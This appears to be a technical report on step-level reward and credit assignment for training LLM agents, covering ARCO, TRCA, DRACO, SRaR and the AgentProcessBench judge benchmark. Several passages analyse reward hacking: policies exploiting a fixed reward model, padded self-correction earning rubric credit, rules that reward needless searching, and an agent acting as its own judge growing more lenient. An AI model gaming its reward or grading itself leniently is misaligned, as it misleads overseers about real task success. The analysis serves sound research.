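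The split would have a clearer meaning if each step earned the change it makes in the chance of success. Say an agent has a 40% chance at the start, 60% after its first search, 90% after its second, and then answers correctly. The steps earn 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) proves that these contributions add up to the outcome minus the chance of success at the start, which here is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) similarly showed in *RUDDER* that, for reinforcement learning in general, the best way to spread a final reward is to give each step the change in expected return, because training can then judge an action without waiting for later rewards.

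ARCO's loss doesn't determine this split. Tian and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adding supervision for the steps themselves.

### Can a bad route to a right answer lose credit?

ARCO doesn't train the policy on a step's score alone. It uses the reward-to-go, which is the sum of the scores from that step to the end, and compares it with the average for the same position:

$$G_t = \sum_{k\ge t} s_k, \qquad A_t = \alpha\,\big(G_t - \bar{G}_{b(t)}\big)$$

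Here $\alpha$ is a scaling factor and $\bar{G}_{b(t)}$ is the mean reward-to-go in the batch for steps in the same group $b(t)$. First searches form one group, second searches another, and final actions have their own. If first searches average 0.6 and final actions average 0.3, a reward-to-go of 0.5 counts against a first search but in favour of a final action. With one average for all steps, final actions would be penalised just for coming late.

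The reward-to-go lets an early search share in the success it makes possible. But it interacts oddly with the sum constraint. When the scores add up exactly to the outcome, the reward-to-go is

$$G_t = R(\tau) - \sum_{k<t} s_k$$

and the step's own score has dropped out. Here are three successful attempts, with invented scores:

| Attempt | Step scores | Reward-to-go |
|---|---|---|
| Credit spread over the steps | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 |
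| All credit on the answer | 0, 0, 1 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Poor first search, then a recovery | −0.3, 0.6, 0.7 | 1.0, 1.3, 0.7 |

The poor first search has a reward-to-go of 1, the same as the good one in the first row. Since the baseline compares first searches with one another, training reinforces both equally. The −0.3 changes only the second search's reward-to-go, which rises to 1.3.

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule behind this for its own system, which also adds up undiscounted rewards from each turn onward. Each turn's credit equals its own reward plus the next turn's credit. A low score therefore changes how a step compares with later steps in the same attempt, but not how it compares with a better first step in another attempt.

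The guessed "1755" is a one-step success, so its score has to be 1. The mean of three scores can reach 1 only if every criterion gets the maximum. During the warm-up, a criterion such as "a retrieved passage supports this answer" would therefore have to score +1, even though the agent retrieved nothing.

ARCO can still discourage guessing, because the judge's fit is imperfect. During reinforcement learning, the judge scores an answer without access to the reference answer. If one in ten guesses is right, the score with the smallest squared error is 0.1, while a well-supported answer at the end of a careful attempt might bring the total to 0.8. The policy is then trained on the judge's 0.1, even when the guess is right.

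ARCO penalises a bad route only to the extent that it usually leads to wrong answers. If the agent has memorised the founding years of universities and its unsupported answers are nearly always right, the judge will learn to score them near 1. A judge that predicted outcomes more accurately would penalise these answers even less. *SWE-TRACE* instead adds its rubric score to the test result, so two successful repairs can earn different rewards.

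Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that spreading a delayed reward over the steps, without changing any attempt's total, leaves the best policy the same. If ARCO's scores summed exactly to each attempt's total reward, putting credit on the wrong step could slow learning but wouldn't change which behaviour is best. However, the scores also couldn't favour a correct answer supported by evidence over one reached by luck.

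### Updating the judge and the policy together

In each round of training, the judge scores the policy's new attempts, and then both models learn from them. For the first few passes through the data, the policy learns only from whether its answers are right or wrong, while the judge adapts to the new attempts. After that, the judge's scores become the policy's reward.

*Cooper* (2025) offers some evidence from mathematics for updating the judge along with the policy. With a fixed reward model, accuracy on 500 test problems fell from 58% to below 52% around training step 120, while the reward rose to nearly 1. When the reward model was updated along with the policy, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. Later, this report describes similar exploitation of a rubric judge.

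ARCO's judge has a similar safeguard. If it gives failed attempts a total of 0.7, the squared gap pulls the scores back down. But the safeguard needs a reliable answer check for every training question, so ARCO can't replace that check on open-ended work, the original reason for using rubrics as rewards.

It is less clear that the criteria themselves evolve. The criteria are sampled text, so the gradient from the squared gap can't pass through them to improve the wording. It can only change the shared network, while the second term pulls the wording back towards the warm-up. Most new criteria probably arise because the agent has reached a new situation, not because the judge has learned a new standard. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports changes in its rubrics consistent with more concrete criteria, but its comparison with three other jointly trained systems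 doesn't include ARCO.

### Results on three question sets

Tian and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, on three sets of questions. HotpotQA questions need two facts, 2WikiMultiHopQA questions involve comparisons and chains of facts, and MuSiQue questions each combine two to four simpler ones. They used 2,000 questions from each set for training and 500 for evaluation. The policy and the judge started from the same base model, and every competing method had the same warm-up. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference.

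| Question set and model | Warm-up only | Best other method | ARCO | ARCO's lead in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 35.4 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 9 |
| HotpotQA, Llama | 28.0 | 35.0 | 36.4 | 7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen | 60.8 | 63.4 | 65.2 | 9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Llama | 51.0 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 7 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen | 23.2 | 26.6 | 27.4 | 4 |
| MuSiQue, Llama | 12.6 | 18.8 | 21.6 | 14 |

In five of the six rows, the best method other than ARCO was Search-R1 or R1-Searcher, which reward only a correct final answer. The exception was MuSiQue with Qwen, where *Rubrics as Rewards*, which uses fixed whole-answer rubrics, came second. Two other methods with whole-attempt rubrics, CARMO and RLER, scored 34.8% and 32.2% on HotpotQA with Qwen, below the agent's 35.4% before any reinforcement learning. A rubric for the whole attempt may therefore be worse than no rubric when a program can check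 the answer.

ARCO's lead is small, at 50 questions out of 3,000. A score near 43% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points. ARCO came first in all six rows, which is better evidence than its result in any one row.

For each method, Tian and colleagues also used the 500 development questions to pick the highest-scoring checkpoint (a saved version of the model), and they report its score on those same questions. Choosing the best of several noisy scores makes all the methods look better than they are. It would favour ARCO in particular only if ARCO's scores fluctuated more or it had more checkpoints to choose from.

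The main results also give one number per setting, with no spread over repeated training runs. Ma and colleagues, working on different tasks, trained every reinforcement learning method three times and found standard deviations from less than half a point to more than seven. If ARCO's results vary even moderately between runs, a lead of one or two points could disappear if the training were repeated.

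### Removing parts of the judge

Tian and colleagues also trained agents with reduced versions of the judge. One version predicts scores without writing any criteria. Another uses three fixed criteria for the whole dataset. A third writes new criteria but can't see the earlier steps. For three of the settings, the scores were:

| Judge | HotpotQA, Qwen | HotpotQA, Llama | 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
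| No written criteria | 39.8 | 35.2 | 62.4 |
| Three fixed criteria | 38.0 | 35.0 | 63.8 |
| New criteria, no history | 41.6 | 35.4 | 64.6 |
| Full ARCO | 42.8 | 36.4 | 65.2 |

Without written criteria, ARCO scores lower than the best outcome-only method in both Qwen columns, so the criteria seem to help. The evidence that writing new criteria for every action works better than using fixed ones comes mostly from the first column, where the difference is 4.8 points, or 24 questions. The difference is 1.4 points in each of the other two columns.

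Hiding the history from the judge lowers the score by only 0.2 to 1.8 points across all six settings. Without the history, the judge can't detect repeated searches or final answers that no passage supports, which are faults that step-by-step criteria should be good at catching. Either these faults are rare in these short attempts, or the full judge makes little use of the history.

The results don't show how much of ARCO's lead comes from joint training, because none of the three versions freezes the judge while keeping the rest of ARCO the same. AgentPRM does stay frozen, and it scored 38.6% on HotpotQA with Qwen, but it also has no written criteria and learns its step values differently.

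These versions also leave open whether it matters which step gets the credit. On tasks where an agent changes a database or file system, *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) found that progress-based signals credited only one turn in 98% of attempts. Using a control that shuffled the credit, it concludes that concentrating credit on so few turns causes the harm, and that placing it on the right turn isn't what helps. On this view, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) could train an agent better than (0, 0, 1) even if the searches deserved no credit.

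Ma and colleagues reached a different conclusion using AppWorld, a set of tasks across simulated apps. They reran each task's checks after every turn, for example whether the agent had moved an alarm, and rewarded the turn that made a new check pass. A 4B model rewarded this way completed 71.5% of the standard test tasks, compared with 65.4% when the same total reward went to the attempt as a whole. Spreading the reward for progress over the agent's tokens didn't help either. The conclusions may differ because the two sets of tasks differ in how many turns make visible progress.

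The same shuffle would be easy to try on ARCO. It would change which step gets which score but keep each attempt's total the same. If the agent learned just as well from the shuffled scores, any benefit from the criteria would not come from identifying the right step.

### Guessing the action from its rubric

If criteria are specific to an action, a reader should be able to tell which action they describe. Tian and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o-mini a rubric and four actions from the same attempt, without the question or the history, and asking it to choose the action the rubric was written for. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

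| Question set | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 54.8% | 50.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 48.8% | 42.5% |
| MuSiQue | 44.8% | 43.3% |

The reader does much better than chance, but a rubric that revealed only the type of action would produce a higher score than either model achieved. With three searches allowed, a HotpotQA attempt that contains four different actions will normally have three searches and one answer. Knowing only the type, the reader would identify every answer and a third of the searches. The test's mix is about 60% searches and 40% answers, so the reader would be right about 60% of the time.

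The reader also made mistakes that weren't about type. On HotpotQA it matched 50.3% of Qwen's searches and 43.7% of Llama's, so the criteria for searches contain some information about what the agent was looking for. It matched only about 61% of final answers, which means the criteria often didn't make clear that the action was an answer.

In one failure, the agent had found astronaut Bertalan Farkas's birth date and searched for that of another astronaut, Hans Schlegel. The criterion referred only to "the missing person's birth date", without naming Schlegel, and the reader chose a search for Farkas. In another case, the agent had to submit "November 2004" because it had no searches left. The criteria included a warning against unsupported guesses, so the reader preferred another search.

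Vague wording like this makes the judgement harder to audit, because someone reading "the missing person's birth date" can't tell whether the judge identified the right astronaut. The score can still be right, because the judge has the history and can work out who the missing person is.

GPT-4o-mini also rated how specific the rubrics were when it could see the question, history and action. The average was about 4 out of 5, where 4 means a rubric is clearly specific to the action. Much of that specificity evidently depends on reading the rubric with its context.

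A high matching score could even be a bad sign, because the judge writes its criteria after seeing the action and may just restate what the agent did. If the agent searches for the wrong astronaut and the criterion is that the query targets that astronaut, the reader will easily match the criterion to the action and the search will pass. The matching test can't distinguish such a criterion from a good one. The judge could avoid this by writing the criteria from the question and history before it sees the action.

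### More criteria, larger judges and the cost

Tian and colleagues varied the number of criteria per step on HotpotQA with Qwen. One criterion gave 41.0%, three gave 42.8%, five gave 41.4%, seven gave 40.6% and nine gave 42.4%. The best and worst results differ by only 11 questions, too few to show that three is best. The extra criteria mostly repeated the others. Nine criteria covered only about three different themes on average, and in one example with seven, all seven were identical. Criteria with the same meaning sometimes received slightly different scores for the same action. Tian and colleagues suggest that repetition may give important themes more weight, but these score differences would also be expected if scores depend partly on a criterion's place in the list.

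The judge's size made even less difference to the Qwen agent, which scored 42.8% with a 0.6B judge, 42.4% with 1.7B, 42.8% with 4B and 42.0% with 8B. Tian and colleagues suggest that a small judge may be easier to keep in step with a changing agent. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* describes another jointly trained system in which a 0.6B judge is enough, with an average of 70.0 over twelve benchmarks. The paper attributes this to rubrics that contain the solution, so the judge only has to check an answer against it. ARCO's small judge, by contrast, has to write the criteria itself without knowing the answer.

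The flat scores may also follow from the sum constraint, since a better judge can add little if the reward-to-go mostly reproduces the outcome. The model family seems to matter slightly more than size. Replacing the 4B Qwen judge with Llama lowered the Qwen agent's score to 41.4%, a difference of seven questions. Giving the Llama agent a Qwen judge raised its score from 36.4% to 37.2%, a difference of four.

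All of this evidence comes from small models that make at most seven moves in a closed set of paragraphs, where an action can do little worse than waste a search. Training with the judge's scores took 1 hour 22 minutes to reach the best checkpoint on HotpotQA with Qwen, and 15 hours 29 minutes on MuSiQue, where attempts can be longer. These times exclude the earlier stage that used only outcome rewards. The judge has to write and score a new rubric at every step, so longer attempts take more computation to judge.

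## TRCA and DRACO, which avoid a judge call at every step

TRCA and DRACO give each step its own credit with fewer judge calls than ARCO, which judges every action. TRCA replaces the judge with fixed rules that a program checks. DRACO has a judge assess each finished attempt, then divides the result among the steps the judge cites.

### Rules that a program can check

*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks that an agent nearly always fails. Early in training, a 1.5B model failed 96.5% of its attempts, and 85.6% of its groups of attempts contained no success, so an outcome reward had nothing to reinforce in those groups. Human annotators and GPT-4o found a useful signal in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts. That figure overstates how many actions were useful, because it counts any command that the environment executed, whether or not it helped.

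Before training, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol writes 15 yes-or-no rules for each type of task. There are three types: household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation; shopping in WebShop, a mock online shop; and answering questions with a search tool. Each set has five rules of each kind:

| Kind of rule | Putting two pencils in a drawer | Answering a question |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A second pencil comes into view | A search returns a result the agent hasn't seen |
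| Invalidity | The command names an object that isn't there | The agent answers before finding any relevant evidence |
| Execution | The agent puts the first pencil in the drawer | The agent reads a relevant passage |

A parser fills in blanks in the rules from the instruction. Here the blanks are the object, how many the user wants and where they should go. After each action, another program compares the situation before and after, and extracts facts such as where each pencil is. A rule fires only if those facts establish its condition. The rules have no access to the reference answer or to the outcome of the attempt.

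In one worked example, the agent goes to a desk and sees a pencil, which triggers one evidence rule and one execution rule. It puts the pencil in a drawer and then returns to the desk, although it had already seen that the desk held only one pencil. This wasted trip also earns evidence credit, because one rule rewards confirming that a searched place has no pencils left.

The example also raises doubts about what information the parser receives. One execution rule rewards going to the desk, the side table or a particular drawer. The successful attempt needs exactly these three of the room's seven places, yet the instruction mentions only a drawer. Zhang and colleagues state that the parser uses only the instruction and fixed information about the benchmark. If it also received the pencils' locations, the reward would reveal part of the solution, as *SWE-TRACE*'s rubrics may do.

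### From rules to step credit

TRCA calculates two rewards for each step. The foundational reward counts every rule that fires:

$$r^F_t = \frac{b_E}{5}\,e_t + \frac{b_X}{5}\,x_t - \frac{b_I}{5}\,v_t$$

Here $e_t$, $x_t$ and $v_t$ are the numbers of evidence, execution and invalidity rules that fire at step $t$, and each $b$ is the most that one kind of rule can add or subtract. The breakthrough reward counts evidence and execution rules only the first time they fire in an attempt. If $\Phi_t$ is the total value of the rules that have fired by step $t$, each counted once, then

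$$r^B_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = 0.2\,r^F_t + 0.8\,r^B_t.$$

With an invented budget of 0.5 for each kind, a rule adds 0.10 the first time it fires and 0.02 each time after that. Each invalidity rule that fires subtracts 0.02.

The training program then calculates each step's reward-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, including the outcome, with later rewards multiplied by 0.95 for each step of delay. It compares these totals among steps where the agent was in a similar situation, such as on the same product page with the same options selected. This comparison gives each step an advantage, which the program adds to the attempt's ordinary outcome advantage.

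This lets TRCA favour the careful attempt at the Tokarev question over the lucky guess. Guessing "1755" straight away triggers an invalidity rule and earns no evidence credit, so the attempt that searches first gets the higher advantage even though both give the right answer. ARCO's sum constraint works against this preference.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed or, for search, the average percentage of exactly matching answers over seven question sets.

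| Test and model size | Outcome reward only | GiGPO | Best earlier method | TRCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 77.9 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 92.0 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 83.3 | 90.8 | 93.3 | 94.5 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 71.4 | 65.0 | 75.5 | 78.4 |
| WebShop, 7B | 75.0 | 72.8 | 80.3 | 83.8 |
| Search, 3B | – | 42.1 | 43.5 | 45.4 |
| Search, 7B | – | 47.2 | 47.3 | 48.4 |

GiGPO also compares steps taken in similar situations but has no rubric rewards, so it is the closest match to TRCA without its rules. The rules seem to add most in WebShop, where a program can read the colour, size and price from the page, and least in search, where it has to interpret text. On ALFWorld with the small model, TRCA beats the best earlier method by only 0.3 points, and its results had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over three training runs.

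TRCA also learned faster. On tasks that involve finding two objects, it reached 69.2% success after 3,840 attempts, while training on outcomes alone reached 46.7% after 6,400.

Removing either reward lowered performance on all three types of task, and removing the breakthrough reward lowered it more. Without the foundational reward, the small model's success on ALFWorld fell from 92.0% to 88.3%. That reward includes both penalties for invalid actions and credit for repeated evidence, so the drop doesn't show which of them was useful.

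### Dividing one judgement among the steps

In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) keep the judge but have it assess whole attempts. They trained agents on AppWorld without using its success checks, because many real tasks have none.

The agent makes six attempts at each task. GPT-5.4 writes criteria from the instruction, adds more after reading each attempt, and merges them into one list. For a task about accepting payment requests from coworkers and friends, the criteria included "Approved all and only eligible requests". The judge marks each criterion as passed, failed or not applicable, and a separate call cites the steps responsible. A program then drops any criterion that none of the six attempts failed. The process takes about 20 judge calls for all six attempts, whereas judging every step separately would take about 90 if attempts averaged 15 steps.

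An attempt that passes $p$ of the remaining criteria and fails $f$ gets the reward

$$R = \frac{p-f}{p+f}$$

and the usual comparison within the group turns this into an advantage $A$. To divide $A$ among the steps, the program first calculates each step's quality $Q_j$, the share of the criteria citing step $j$ that the attempt passed. Steps without citations get the average quality. The weight $w_j$ is $Q_j$ if $A$ is positive or zero, and $1-Q_j$ if it is negative, so good steps get most of the reinforcement and bad steps most of the blame. Each of the $n_j$ tokens in step $j$ then gets the advantage

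$$a_j = A\,\frac{N}{n_j}\,\frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in all the steps. The total over the attempt is still $AN$, as it would be if every token had the advantage $A$.

In one attempt from a training run, the agent passed two criteria and failed three, so its reward was −0.2. The rest of its group did worse, so its advantage was positive. The credit divided as follows:

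| Step | Criteria passed | Criteria failed | Quality | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 23% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 14% |

Steps 4 and 6 each contributed to two failures and one pass, yet training makes them more likely. The weights can't be negative, so the formula can shrink the update on a bad step but never reverse it, which also limits the harm from a mistaken judge. Steps 1 and 2 got the highest quality scores from a single broad criterion that cited six of the seven steps. Such limited evidence is typical, since the median step has only one citation.

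The formula also shifts credit from long steps to short ones, even when the judge rates them equally. If two such steps have 40 and 160 tokens and the advantage is 1, ordinary training gives them totals of 40 and 160, while DRACO gives each 100. Comparing DRACO with a version that has no step credit therefore tests the combined effect of the judge's verdicts and this shift. Separating the two would require a version that gives all steps equal weight.

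### Results on AppWorld and τ-bench

Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 AppWorld tasks. They tested it on 168 standard AppWorld tasks and 417 harder ones, some with unfamiliar apps. They also tested it on 97 banking customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark it hadn't trained on. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training | AppWorld, standard | Standard, all three tries | AppWorld, harder | τ-bench |
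|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 47.6 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| AppWorld's success checks | 80.0 | 63.3 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| Fixed rubric and step credit | 81.9 | 65.5 | 59.4 | 18.7 |
| Changing rubrics | 82.1 | 66.3 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
| DRACO (changing rubrics and step credit) | 85.3 | 72.8 | 61.5 | 20.4 |
| DRACO with the agent as judge | 81.1 | 65.5 | 61.0 | 21.1 |

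DRACO gains 15.9 points on the standard tasks, but training with random rewards also raised the score to 74.0%, so part of the gain may not depend on the rubrics. Training mostly made the agent more consistent. The share of tasks it solved in all three tries rose by 25.2 points, while the share it solved at least once rose by only 3.9 points.

Step credit added 3.2 points with changing rubrics and 0.8 with the fixed one. A plausible explanation is that attempts soon passed nearly all the fixed criteria, which left the judge little basis for telling good steps from bad. In the last quarter of training, the verdicts couldn't be used to divide credit in 91.9% of attempts with the fixed rubric, compared with 56.5% under DRACO. However, the 3.2 points amount to about five tasks, and the experiment doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

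The evidence from τ-bench is weaker. DRACO's gain of 4.6 points amounts to between four and five tasks. The 5.3-point gain in the paper's abstract comes from the version in which the agent judges itself.

DRACO also beat training on AppWorld's own success checks by 5.3 points on the standard tasks. Some of this lead probably comes from the knowledge of GPT-5.4, a stronger model than the agent, because its criteria can identify what the agent did wrong and a pass-or-fail check can't. When the agent judged itself, the lead shrank to 1.1 points, and the judging cost for 100 training updates fell from $1,607 to $316. But the agent was a more lenient judge than GPT-5.4, and it became more lenient during training. Gandhi and colleagues had successive versions of the agent redo GPT-5.4's judgements, using one call per attempt and no reasoning. Of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed, the agent passed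 22.1% in the first quarter of training and 34.9% in the last.

None of this establishes that the credit goes to the right steps, as the paper acknowledges. Shuffling the weights within each attempt, as in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, would help test whether it does.

### Two safeguards from mathematical reasoning

DRACO's only reward is its rubric. A system that can also check the final answer has to combine rubric credit with the result of that check. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this called SRaR, which was tested on mathematics and code, not on agents. In 1,000 mathematical solutions, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct. A single reward for the whole solution gives all of these steps the wrong credit.

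SRaR's judge reads each solution and assigns every criterion to a step. The training program then compares each step's rubric score with the scores for the same step number in other attempts at the problem. If every attempt does equally well on step 2, nobody gets rubric credit for it. The program also calculates the outcome advantage from outcomes alone (including a small reward for correct formatting) and adds the rubric credit afterwards:

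$$\hat{A}_{k,i} = \frac{R_i-\mu_R}{\sigma_R} + \frac{d_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $R_i$ is the outcome reward of attempt $i$, $d_{k,i}$ is the rubric score of its step $k$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations over the attempts. With four attempts and invented scores for step 2, and leaving out the formatting reward:

| Attempt | Outcome advantage | Rubric score | Rubric credit | Step 2 advantage |
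|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, good step | +1 | 0.4 | +1 | +2 |
| Right answer, bad step | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, good step | −1 | 0.4 | +1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, bad step | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Training no longer reinforces the bad step in the second attempt or penalises the good one in the third.

The outcome needs its own baseline because a high rubric score could otherwise outweigh a wrong answer. If the last attempt, which gets the answer wrong, filled step 2 with needless rechecking and scored 1.2 for it while the others scored 0, adding these scores to the outcomes before computing advantages would give rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 1.2. The advantages would be 0.43, 0.43, −1.71 and 0.85, so the padded wrong answer would be reinforced most. Under SRaR, that attempt's other steps keep an advantage of −1 if their rubric scores don't vary.

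However, the padded step still scores well. Its rubric credit of +1.73 brings its total to +0.73, while step 2 in the two correct attempts gets only +0.42. Xie and colleagues' claim that no attempt can inflate its overall advantage by gaming the rubric is too strong. In their experiments on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, 26.5% of attempts still got stuck in repeated self-correction with SRaR, down from 48.1% with *Rubrics as Rewards*.

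DRACO's average accuracy on six mathematical tests was 3.57 points higher than that of *Rubrics as Rewards* with an 8B model and 2.75 points higher with a 32B model. Training collapsed without the comparison across attempts. Applying that comparison to agents would need some care, because one attempt's second step may be a search while another's is the final answer. TRCA's grouping by situation suits agents better.

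### When step rewards change the best policy

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999) worked out when extra step rewards are safe in this sense, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and for each move from $s$ to $s'$ add the reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Their theorem states that the best policies then stay the same in every environment. If the extra reward doesn't have this form, there is some environment where it changes the best policy. For tasks that end, the potential must be zero at the end. The extra rewards from any state onward then add up to $-\Phi(s)$, whatever the agent does.

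TRCA's breakthrough reward resembles this but doesn't meet the condition. It omits the discount of 0.95 used in training, and the agent keeps its accumulated credit at the end. An attempt that triggers more rules therefore receives more reward, even with the same answer. The foundational reward also rewards the same evidence repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that TRCA leaves the best policy unchanged.

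With the invented budgets from earlier, this can reward needless searching. Say the agent already has enough evidence to be certain of the answer:

- Answering now earns 1 for the outcome and 0.10 for the execution rule about answering, or 1.10.
- Searching once more finds another supporting passage, which triggers a new evidence rule worth 0.10 and two old ones worth 0.02 each. The answer is then worth 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045, so the total is 1.185.

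If these are the only two actions compared, the search gets an advantage of +1 and the answer gets −1, because dividing by the spread enlarges even a small difference.

Once no new rules are left to trigger, another search earns 0.04, and searching before answering is worth 1.085 in total, less than the 1.10 for answering immediately. The discount then makes answering the better choice, but only if the agent is likely to be right. With a 40% chance of being right, answering is worth 0.50 on average, while searching first is worth 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.515. The same calculation applies after every search, so the agent does best by searching until it is almost out of steps. The rule against repeated actions doesn't prevent this as long as each query is different and brings up new results. Smaller budgets would weaken the effect.

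Changing TRCA's rewards to meet the condition would remove this incentive, but it would also defeat much of TRCA's purpose. If every attempt failed, all actions from the same state would have the same total reward, $-\Phi(s)$, and the agent would learn nothing from them. The rewards also couldn't favour a supported answer over a lucky guess, except to the extent that gathering evidence makes a correct answer more likely.

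SRaR's rubric credit doesn't meet the condition either, because it depends on how the other attempts scored. The theorem doesn't apply directly to DRACO, which has no outcome reward to preserve. DRACO keeps each attempt's total push the same, but this doesn't guarantee the same best policy. If a successful attempt has two good steps and a pointless search that no criterion cites, the search gets the average quality of 1 and so receives a third of the credit. DRACO relies on its judge to detect the waste. In practice, the average number of steps DRACO's agent took on the standard AppWorld tasks fell from 18.7 to 14.7.

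### What rules detect and what needs a judge

A program can reliably check anything the environment reports in a fixed format, such as whether a call is malformed, whether a result number exists, whether an action repeats the last one without changing anything, or whether the pencil is now in the drawer. These checks take almost no compute, and they don't become more lenient as the agent changes. The agent can still exploit them by triggering a rule without making progress, as in the searching example.

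Checking for known names is less reliable. A rule that looks for "Tokarev" in a search result also fires when the result is about a different Tokarev, and it misses a passage that calls the right one only "the professor". Relevance is harder still to check. One of TRCA's search rules fires when a passage "reduces ambiguity among candidate answers", and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how a program could decide that without a language model.

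Many of DRACO's criteria depend on what the user meant. For the payment requests, a program can confirm that each approval went through, but someone has to work out which senders count as coworkers or friends. A developer could write a check for this one task, as AppWorld's designers did, but 84.4% of DRACO's criteria apply to only one task, so writing a check for each would take a lot of work. A judge can handle such criteria without special programming, though it makes mistakes, which RuVerBench measures.

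Judges also evaluate some things that a program could check. DRACO's fixed rubric has 21 criteria, including whether the agent writes runnable Python and whether it calls real functions. Untrained agents most often failed the criterion about not displaying passwords and other secrets, which they failed in 81.8% of attempts. A program with a list of the secrets could catch most of those failures by searching the agent's messages and printed output.

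## AgentProcessBench, a test of whether judges label steps as people do

Training an agent on a judge's step scores makes sense only if the judge can tell good steps from bad ones. *AgentProcessBench*, published in March 2026, checks this by comparing language models' labels for an agent's steps with people's labels for the same steps. It contains 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps in total. The trajectories come from five models, ranging from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, which each attempted the same 200 tasks.

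The tasks come in equal numbers from four older tests. One is HotpotQA, which ARCO's experiments also used; here the agent has a tool for searching Wikipedia. GAIA contains harder research questions, for which the agent browses the web and reads files. BFCL tests calls to software functions over several turns. In τ²-Bench, the agent handles customer service under a written company policy.

### Three labels and a rule about uncorrected mistakes

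Annotators gave every step one of three labels:

- **+1:** the step is factually correct and clearly advances the task. Spotting and repairing an earlier mistake also counts.
- **0:** the step is reasonable but changes little, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error, or restating a plan.
- **−1:** the step is wrong or harmful. The agent misreads a tool's output, invents evidence, breaks a policy, or repeats a failed action without changing its approach.

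These definitions work like a fixed rubric with a single overall verdict per step.

Every step that depends on an earlier mistake also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. In the question about Sergei Tokarev's university, a search for "Tokarev" that brings up another man of that name might get a 0. If the agent then assumes this is the right man, that step gets −1, and so does its search for the wrong man's university, even if the query is well worded. If it notices the mix-up and searches for the full name, it gets +1 again.

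The rule spares annotators from having to decide how good a sensible search for the wrong university is. It also means that a long run of −1 labels may reflect only one mistake. The effect shows in the failed attempts:

| Source | Steps per attempt, failed | Steps per attempt, successful | Steps labelled +1, failed | Steps labelled +1, successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5.2 | 2.7 | 25.5% | 82.3% |
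| GAIA | 7.8 | 4.0 | 27.1% | 80.9% |
| BFCL | 9.6 | 11.5 | 64.3% | 91.8% |
| τ²-Bench | 15.8 | 12.6 | 47.3% | 89.3% |

Successful attempts contain mistakes too. Between 3.8% and 14.0% of their steps got −1, depending on the source.

### How well people agree with each other

Two annotators labelled each trajectory separately, then settled their differences by discussion. Before the discussion, they agreed on 89.1% of steps. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, because most steps are good. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.767, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two figures imply that chance alone would produce about 53% agreement.

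The annotators could see official solutions and labels suggested by DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may have led both annotators to the same answer. To check this, *AgentProcessBench* had a separate group relabel 100 trajectories without the models' suggestions. The new labels matched the original ones on 84.06% of steps.

AgentProcessBench concludes that the suggestions mostly made the work easier and added little bias. This is plausible, since the final labels matched the three models on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, so people often overruled them. But the five-point drop means the suggestions may have had some influence. The original labels had already been through discussion, which should have removed careless errors and made them easier for a new group to match.

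The 84% is probably the more useful of the two human figures for evaluating the judges. A model that matched 95% of the labels would reproduce this group's labelling habits as well as recognise good steps.

### The judges' scores

The team gave 20 models the full trajectory, the tool definitions and the labelling rules, and asked them to reason about each step before labelling it. "Step labels" in the table is the percentage of all steps on which the judge's label matched the human label. "First error" is the percentage of trajectories in which the judge and the annotators gave their first −1 to the same step, or in which neither gave a −1.

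| Judge | Step labels | First error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, extended reasoning | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, minimal reasoning | 78.3 | 55.0 |
| Kimi K2.5, extended reasoning | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8 | 61.1 |
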